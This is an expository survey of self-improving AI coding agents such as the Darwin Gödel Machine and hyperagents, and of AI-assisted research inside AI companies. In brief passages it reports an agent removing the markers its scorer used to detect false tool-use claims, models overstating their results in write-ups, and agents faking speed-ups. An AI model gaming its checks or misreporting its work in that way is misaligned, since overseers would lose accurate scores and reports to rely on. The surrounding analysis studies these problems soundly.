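*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues, sorts self-improving agents by what they change. Some update the weights of their foundation model, which is slow but can improve performance across many tasks. Others update the scaffold, which is usually faster and easier to undo. Many of these agents change only their prompts, memory or tools. The agents closest to a seed AI can edit the whole scaffold, including the code that makes the edits.

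The survey also suggests that earlier attempts got stuck because they had to search through low-level code or raw weights, whereas a language model can propose changes that make sense to a programmer. Another problem with EURISKO was that it depended heavily on its user to judge results and discard unproductive rules of thumb. The newer agents use an automatic test instead.

### AERA and its hand-written seed

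In 2013 and 2014, Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues described AERA, the system Steunebrink was also working on in 2013. People wrote a small seed of goals and knowledge by hand, and AERA, which had no language model, built up a large collection of small models, each predicting what would follow from an event or action. It could run a model forwards to predict what would happen or backwards to plan an action. It tracked how often each model was right and dropped those that failed too often.

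In the main demonstration, an AERA agent called S1 watched two people hold a mock television interview about recycling things like glass bottles and aluminium cans. Its seed included the interviewer's and interviewee's general goals and a short list of the kinds of things involved, but no grammar. S1 learned by observation alone to use about 100 words in a variety of sentences and to point at objects while talking about them.

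The models changed during this process, but the human-written program that created, scored and ran them did not. AERA is therefore closer to Turing's child machine than to a program that redesigns itself. The interview also produced no score that could be compared with those of later systems.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Gödel Agent

Eric Zelikman and colleagues handed the rewriting to a language model in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). People write a short "seed improver", which takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

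new improver = old improver(score for improvers, old improver, language model).

An improver's score depends on the quality of the programs it produces. Suppose the seed raises the average score on a set of test problems from 50% to 60%, and a rewritten improver raises it from 50% to 65%. The rewritten improver scores higher, so it carries out the next round.

Only the improver's code could change, while the language model, the scoring and the test problems stayed fixed. GPT-4 proposed established search methods for the improver, such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good candidates. Weaker models made the results worse, so the method seems to need a model that can already program well.

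The Gödel Agent, by Xunjian Yin and colleagues, is a single program that both does the task and rewrites itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it the first self-referential agent framework based on a language model and inspired by the Gödel machine. The agent replaces its own functions in the computer's memory while it is running, which is called monkey patching, and it can also replace the function that decides on the next change. It tries out new code and learns from the results instead of looking for a proof. Yin and colleagues reported that it outperformed hand-designed agents on mathematical reasoning and other tasks, again with the weights of its language model unchanged.

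In both designs, a program that gets better at the task may not get better at modifying itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Darwin Gödel Machine* by choosing programming as the task.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that calls a foundation model. The agent has only two tools, one that runs commands and one that displays or overwrites whole files. It can change its own code, but not the model, the tests or the procedure that manages the archive.

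Each round has five steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

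The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a fraction a of its tasks and has n such children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent. The archive thus gives weak agents a chance to produce useful descendants. In the main experiment, the best agent's lineage included two changes that temporarily lowered the score.

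Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in six languages. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks the program solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The best open-source agent built by human engineers, among those whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, scored 51% on the same SWE-bench tasks, so the program had roughly caught up with it.

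The changes it made were practical ones that a human engineer would recognise. It learned to view a few lines of a file and replace an exact passage, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. It checked its own solutions and tried again if it had changed nothing or had edited only the test files. It also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and asked a model to pick the best result.

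### How much came from self-modification

The researchers also ran reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
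| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The full system raised its SWE-bench score by 30 points. When the original agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of that gain. Only the other 11 points, which came from letting the improved agents do the editing, are evidence of recursive self-improvement. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit handicapped every later version.

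The 11 points are somewhat uncertain, because a score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, before allowing for differences between runs. The comparison also holds the number of rounds constant but not the budget. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The Polyglot result looks steadier, since three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

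Another measurement supports the claim that the agents became better at modifying themselves. In the full SWE-bench run, where agents modified themselves, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the changes.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that agents with high scores produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure of an agent's performance with the best result among the agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so an agent's own score was a weak guide to how well its descendants would do.

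Their own system judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

estimated promise = tasks passed by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tasks, and its descendants have passed 20 of 80. Agent B has passed 9 of 20, and its descendants have passed 41 of 80. A's own score is higher, but its clade has passed 32% of its tasks and B's has passed 50%, so the system will usually choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, so that clades with few tests are sometimes chosen too. The correlations with the best later result rose to 0.78 and 0.63, even after the researchers excluded the data most closely tied to that result.

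The Huxley-Gödel Machine also gives out tests one at a time, so it can stop testing a new agent early and return to an older one. The Darwin Gödel Machine puts each new agent through a whole batch, even if the agent keeps failing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so it can have about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

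Wang and colleagues compared the methods using the same starting agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 tests, their system had found an agent that solved 56.7%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had found one that solved 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The saving in computing time is more convincing, since their system used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, another program from 2025, reached 50% before it got stuck in repeated errors. Like the others, it edits all of its own code, but it always uses its best version so far to make the next edit.

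Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of an agent's future descendants could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The last assumption removes the resource demands that made Schmidhuber's design so impractical. The working system has only an estimate based on the descendants it has already tested.

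### Editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a long prompt written by people tells o1 how to diagnose failures, and the agents cannot change it. The prompt is about coding agents, so it is a poor guide to improving at anything else. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues removed it. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with one short instruction to modify any part of the code in a given folder. It cannot change the foundation model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen.

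This freedom brought no clear advantage on Polyglot. The hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. They did much better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine on two tasks outside coding, where it typically scored zero. Their typical accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0% to 71%, and their score for designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

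The starting score of zero on the papers is misleading, because the first agent failed only to give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in that format would be right about half the time. The researchers also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the new tasks by hand, and this version reached 59% and 0.348. The hyperagents' results were not significantly different, so they had replaced some human engineering but had not clearly surpassed it.

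To test the improvement procedure separately, the researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on the papers and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them the new task of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Over 50 rounds, the transferred meta agents typically produced a grader with 63% accuracy, while the original meta agent made no progress. Transferring only the meta agent gave 62%, and transferring only the task agent gave 10%. The hyperagents had apparently learned something general about making improvements.

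The hyperagents had learned, among other things, to keep records. One wrote a module that tracked scores across versions and calculated whether they were rising. Another addition was a memory for explanations and plans. In one entry, the agent noted that version 55 had judged papers too harshly and that version 64 was better balanced but less accurate, and it proposed combining the two. In a later entry, it warned that it was now accepting 94% of papers because it had overcorrected.

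This is good evidence that a program can improve how it improves, but it does not show that the gains compound for long. The graders also started at zero because of the answer format, so a meta agent that had already learned to fix such problems had an easy first gain. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 64% and fresh ones reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the earlier lessons had compounded strongly, the gap should have been larger, though Zhang and colleagues point out that progress gets harder at higher scores, which may have narrowed the gap. They do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

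### Newer systems

Most of these programs edit themselves after studying one failure at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare several attempts first. If the agent fails one task that requires searching, editing and testing, and another that requires editing and memory, the problem is probably editing, since both tasks require it. The agent can also compare its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task and adapt what worked. These comparisons need no extra tests, because the archive already holds the records.

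In results published in August 2026, the evolved scaffold raised the Polyglot score of an unchanged Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model from 50.8% to 93.3%. With the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same scaffold scored 96.9%.

A month later, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applied the hyperagent idea to designing optimizers, programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem. One agent edits the optimizer, and a second edits the prompts that guide both agents. Over 100 rounds, the agents turned a very simple optimizer into versions that beat the best human-made ones on three kinds of problem. The system trains neural networks inside these optimizers but never changes the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that designs the optimizers.

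### A small scaffold around a large model

In every system here since the Self-Taught Optimizer, the editable part is small and readable, while most of the ability lies in a foundation model that the loop does not change. A Polyglot experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much the model matters. Its starting agent solved 14.2% of the tasks with the model o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no other changes, raised this to 32.0%, slightly more than the 30.7% reached after eighty rounds of self-modification with o3-mini.

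The scaffold the program had evolved for o3-mini barely helped other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three more tasks out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but differences this small could easily be noise. Perhaps the scaffold mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the other models did not share.

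On SWE-bench, by contrast, the scaffold made a large difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the tasks in the starting agent and 59.5% in one that had evolved with an older model, while o3-mini went from 23.0% to 33.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already able to solve many more problems than it did in the crude starting agent, so a better scaffold can produce a large jump without making the underlying model more capable.

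These programs meet the first claim behind seed AI only if the model isn't counted as part of the program. People wrote a short core, and the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine has just five authors. But the core would have been useless without a rented model that could already program well. The arrangement also avoids the hardest part of self-legibility, because the agents never have to work out what the model's weights do.

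### Levelling off and overfitting

If the model never changes, the gains should run out once the scaffold lets it use most of its ability, as Ord expects. Most of the experiments are too short to show where the limit is, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves open whether a longer run would have kept improving. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its weak starting agent by 16.7 points in 800 tests, but in another run it needed 8,000 tests to raise a stronger one from 53.2% to 61.4%. The two runs used different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough sign of diminishing returns. The newest systems have few Polyglot tasks left to solve, so that benchmark will soon be unable to show further progress.

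*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that as these systems become more open-ended, it becomes a challenge to keep them improving rather than degenerating.

A search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep lucky results. Suppose a system creates 80 agents that would each solve half of all possible tasks. If it tests each agent on 60 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 6.5 points. The highest score will typically be around 66%, which would look like a 16-point improvement even though all the agents are equally good.

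Retesting on more tasks shows some of this effect. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent on Polyglot scored 38.0% on the tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, and the hyperagents fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8.2 points on SWE-bench and 5.3 points on 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, so most of its gain carried over to new tasks. With GPT-5 in place of the smaller model used in the search, the evolved agent solved 47.8% of those 207 tasks, compared with 48.3% for the leading human-designed agent.

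Some improvements also carry over to a different kind of programming. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent and nearly as many as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a small gain over the starting agent's 20.0%. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so an agent that evolves on them may learn less about navigating a large project.

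A program may also learn to cheat on its test. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent scored well by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect false claims. Cheating was also possible on SWE-bench, because o1 had access to the hidden tests for a failed task and could have instructed the agent to memorise the answers. The researchers checked the changes and found no sign of this. *Hyperagents* keeps the scoring outside the code agents can edit, partly to prevent such cheating, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still exploit the training tasks.

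The Darwin Gödel Machine's creators would like future versions to rewrite their own training programs and so produce new foundation models. They did not attempt this because it requires so much computing power. Making and testing new versions of the scaffold cost $22,000 for 80 rounds, or about $275 per version, while training a leading foundation model costs many millions of dollars.

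## Self-improvement inside large AI companies

The companies that can afford to train foundation models already use them to help build the next ones. In 2026, models write most of Anthropic's code and run experiments for its researchers, and a model at OpenAI has helped train a smaller one. People still choose the goals, judge the results, and supply the money, the computers and much of the data.

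Each round of the loop takes months. Researchers and their AI agents try out changes to the training program on small models, then combine the successful ones in a large training run. They test the new model and use it as an agent to help find the next set of changes. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) sorts such loops by where each round stores its gains: in the training data, the weights, an agent's code, the infrastructure or the research process itself.

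### Training code

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other part of AI development. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, reports that Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work.

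The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considers an engineer who used to spend half the day coding and half on everything else, and assumes that every useful change needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could finish only twice as many changes. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people are also producing code they would once have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so the work would probably never have been done without Claude.

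Staff estimates are another weak measure. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier survey of this kind and concluded that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

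In a more controlled test, each new Claude model receives a program that trains a small AI and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how slow the program was originally, so a real training run, which engineers have already spent years optimising, is very unlikely to see a similar gain.

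### Computing hardware

Google's experience shows that gains on real systems can be much smaller. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of good versions, but it works on programs that Google already uses.

AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important matrix multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut the total training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up about a twentieth of that time before. For a future Google AI chip, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and the chip's designers checked that the circuit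 still worked.

Gemini thus helped to shorten the training of Gemini, which is a real but weak feedback loop. Google would need about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. At Google's scale, though, a saving of 0.7% is worth a great deal of money, and achieving it took much less expert labour than doing the same work by hand.

### Data and weights

Models also produce some of their own training data. In an experiment called R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them. Nobody supplies the answers, so the system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This works while the problems are easy enough for that answer to be right. As they get harder, the model increasingly trains on its own mistakes. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 lists this decline among the main risks of such loops. Another system, SEAL, has a model write its own study notes and then trains the model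 on them. This kind of work began with mathematics and programming because a computer can check many of the answers.

A model changes weights the way people do, by running a training procedure on itself or another model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the stage after the main training run, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still places all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

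Carrying out a known procedure is easier than inventing a better one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested invention directly, by asking models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes.

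GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already learned of the technique and still did not fully solve the task. One technique is a small sample, but the contrast with the 52-fold speed-up is striking. The models are very good at improving a program when someone has fixed the measure of success, and much worse at finding a new idea.

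### Evaluation and research judgement

Companies increasingly use AI to evaluate AI. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. Even so, human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

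Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. But on another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64% and 20% would win 42% overall, so it would still be a worse guide than the researcher.

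A Claude model judging another Claude model may share its blind spots, and agents can cheat on automatic tests, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. The start-up Weco ran into this problem with AIDE², an agent that rewrites another agent's code, when some of its apparent speed-ups turned out to be false. Hidden tests and private scoring prevented cheating better than instructions not to cheat.

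AI agents have had mixed results on complete research projects. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

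The agents did worse when they had no score to raise. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues in Princeton's CRUX project gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the researchers had recorded their predictions beforehand. Two questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the authors were well placed to notice weak work.

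In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that AI developers publish how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's broadest estimate, which covers all its research and development, is that Claude led 26% of the work in August, a figure Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In February the share had been under 1%. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Claude's share of the work is much smaller than its share of the code, which is over 90%, because somebody else usually decides what the code is for.

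### How much faster the work goes

These figures don't show how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find out. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace.

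METR based the public part of this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

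Outsiders cannot check that 80%. The terms of access let Anthropic remove confidential information, and METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. They had seen no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

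A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through more computing power and through better software. Suppose each used to supply half the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Software then has to improve three times as fast, since

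0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

If researchers' labour and computers for experiments matter equally to software, and the supply of computers grows no faster than before, researchers must get 3², or nine, times as much done. Cotra's range for this step is about four to nine. She raises her guess to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits the calculation. But the result is sensitive to the calculation's assumptions. If labour accounted for 70% of software progress instead of half, tripling that progress would take only 4.8 times as much labour.

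Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed a related early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

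### What the loop costs

The code that trains a language model can be short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can reproduce a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, has two main files of about 300 lines each. The program for a leading model is much longer because it has to coordinate thousands of chips and recover when some fail. It is still tiny compared with the weights it produces, so in this narrow sense the core is as small as Turing hoped.

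In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power and made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also reports commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. By October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its computers also serve customers, so none of these sums is the price of a training run.

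Even so, the $5 billion is nearly 17,000 times the $300,000 that Yudkowsky wanted for his first three years, and he expected to rent the hardware for the final run for a couple of million dollars. Good's expectations have held up better. He estimated that ten billion artificial neurons would cost $100 billion, and Anthropic's commitments come to roughly $85 billion in 1965 dollars.

The number of people has grown much less. Mentat put Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026, many of whom do not work on research. That is about 0.04 Manhattan Projects, compared with the 0.3 in McCarthy's joke. Anthropic has committed about $180 million per employee to computing power. The staff figure leaves out everyone who makes the chips, builds the data centres or wrote the text the models learned from, but it supports part of the small-builder inference. A leading AI developer needs a large budget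 but can have a fairly small staff relative to it.

### The new small companies

Some investors are betting that a small team with a large budget is enough. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 after working on AI for chip design at Google. The company wants to use AI to design better chips, which would then train better AI. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation. In August, 机器之心's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026) reported that Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, had left the company to start one for automated AI research.

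Other small teams have built parts of the loop. The same article covers an open 35-billion-weight model for AI research from a Chinese company and Tsinghua University. An undergraduate and a doctoral student directed the project. Weco's agent AIDE² rewrote another agent's code over eight days and produced a better version than the one human engineers had tuned for two years. Weco claims this is only the first of three levels of recursive self-improvement.

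None of these examples shows that a few people can compete in training foundation models without a lot of money. A start-up that raises $300 million can hire very good researchers, but it could pay for only about five and a half days of computing at the rate of Anthropic's short-term spending in the third quarter. To compete without such sums, it would need a much cheaper way to train a model, so it would be betting on insight, as Yudkowsky did.

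### Whether this is a seed AI

The loop can be seen as a larger kind of seed AI, in which the system that improves itself is the whole company, including its models, code, computers and staff. Each model helps produce a better one, which is better at producing the next, and people do a shrinking share of the work. The companies intend to automate more of that work. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

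The other view is that a company with thousands of employees and billions of dollars' worth of computers is a different kind of thing from a program that rewrites itself. Industries have long used their products to make better products, as Intel did with its chips. Claude helps people train a successor rather than reading and correcting its own weights. According to Globaia, METR found that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

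If the people stopped working, a seed AI past its threshold would continue to improve. Today's models could continue to optimise code and run experiments for a while, but the tests by Epoch AI and CRUX suggest that they would do badly at finding new methods and recognising poor results. The second view therefore describes the loop better for now. The loop resembles the partnership of people and computers that Good expected before the first ultraintelligent machine. The first view could become right without any change in the machinery if models learn to do the work that people still do.

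Anthropic argues that the ability to choose good problems may matter less than it seems. Great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before. But the number of good choices people can make and experiments their computers can run would then limit the pace.

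### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects models to take over the remaining work soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner than his colleagues, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

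The main reason for the change was METR's estimate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

its earlier level. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from 2025, in which AI research becomes automated and leads to superintelligence. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives only 1.3. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and most of the best evidence for that estimate is secret.

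The group has also checked its earlier predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario expected to take a year would take 16 months.
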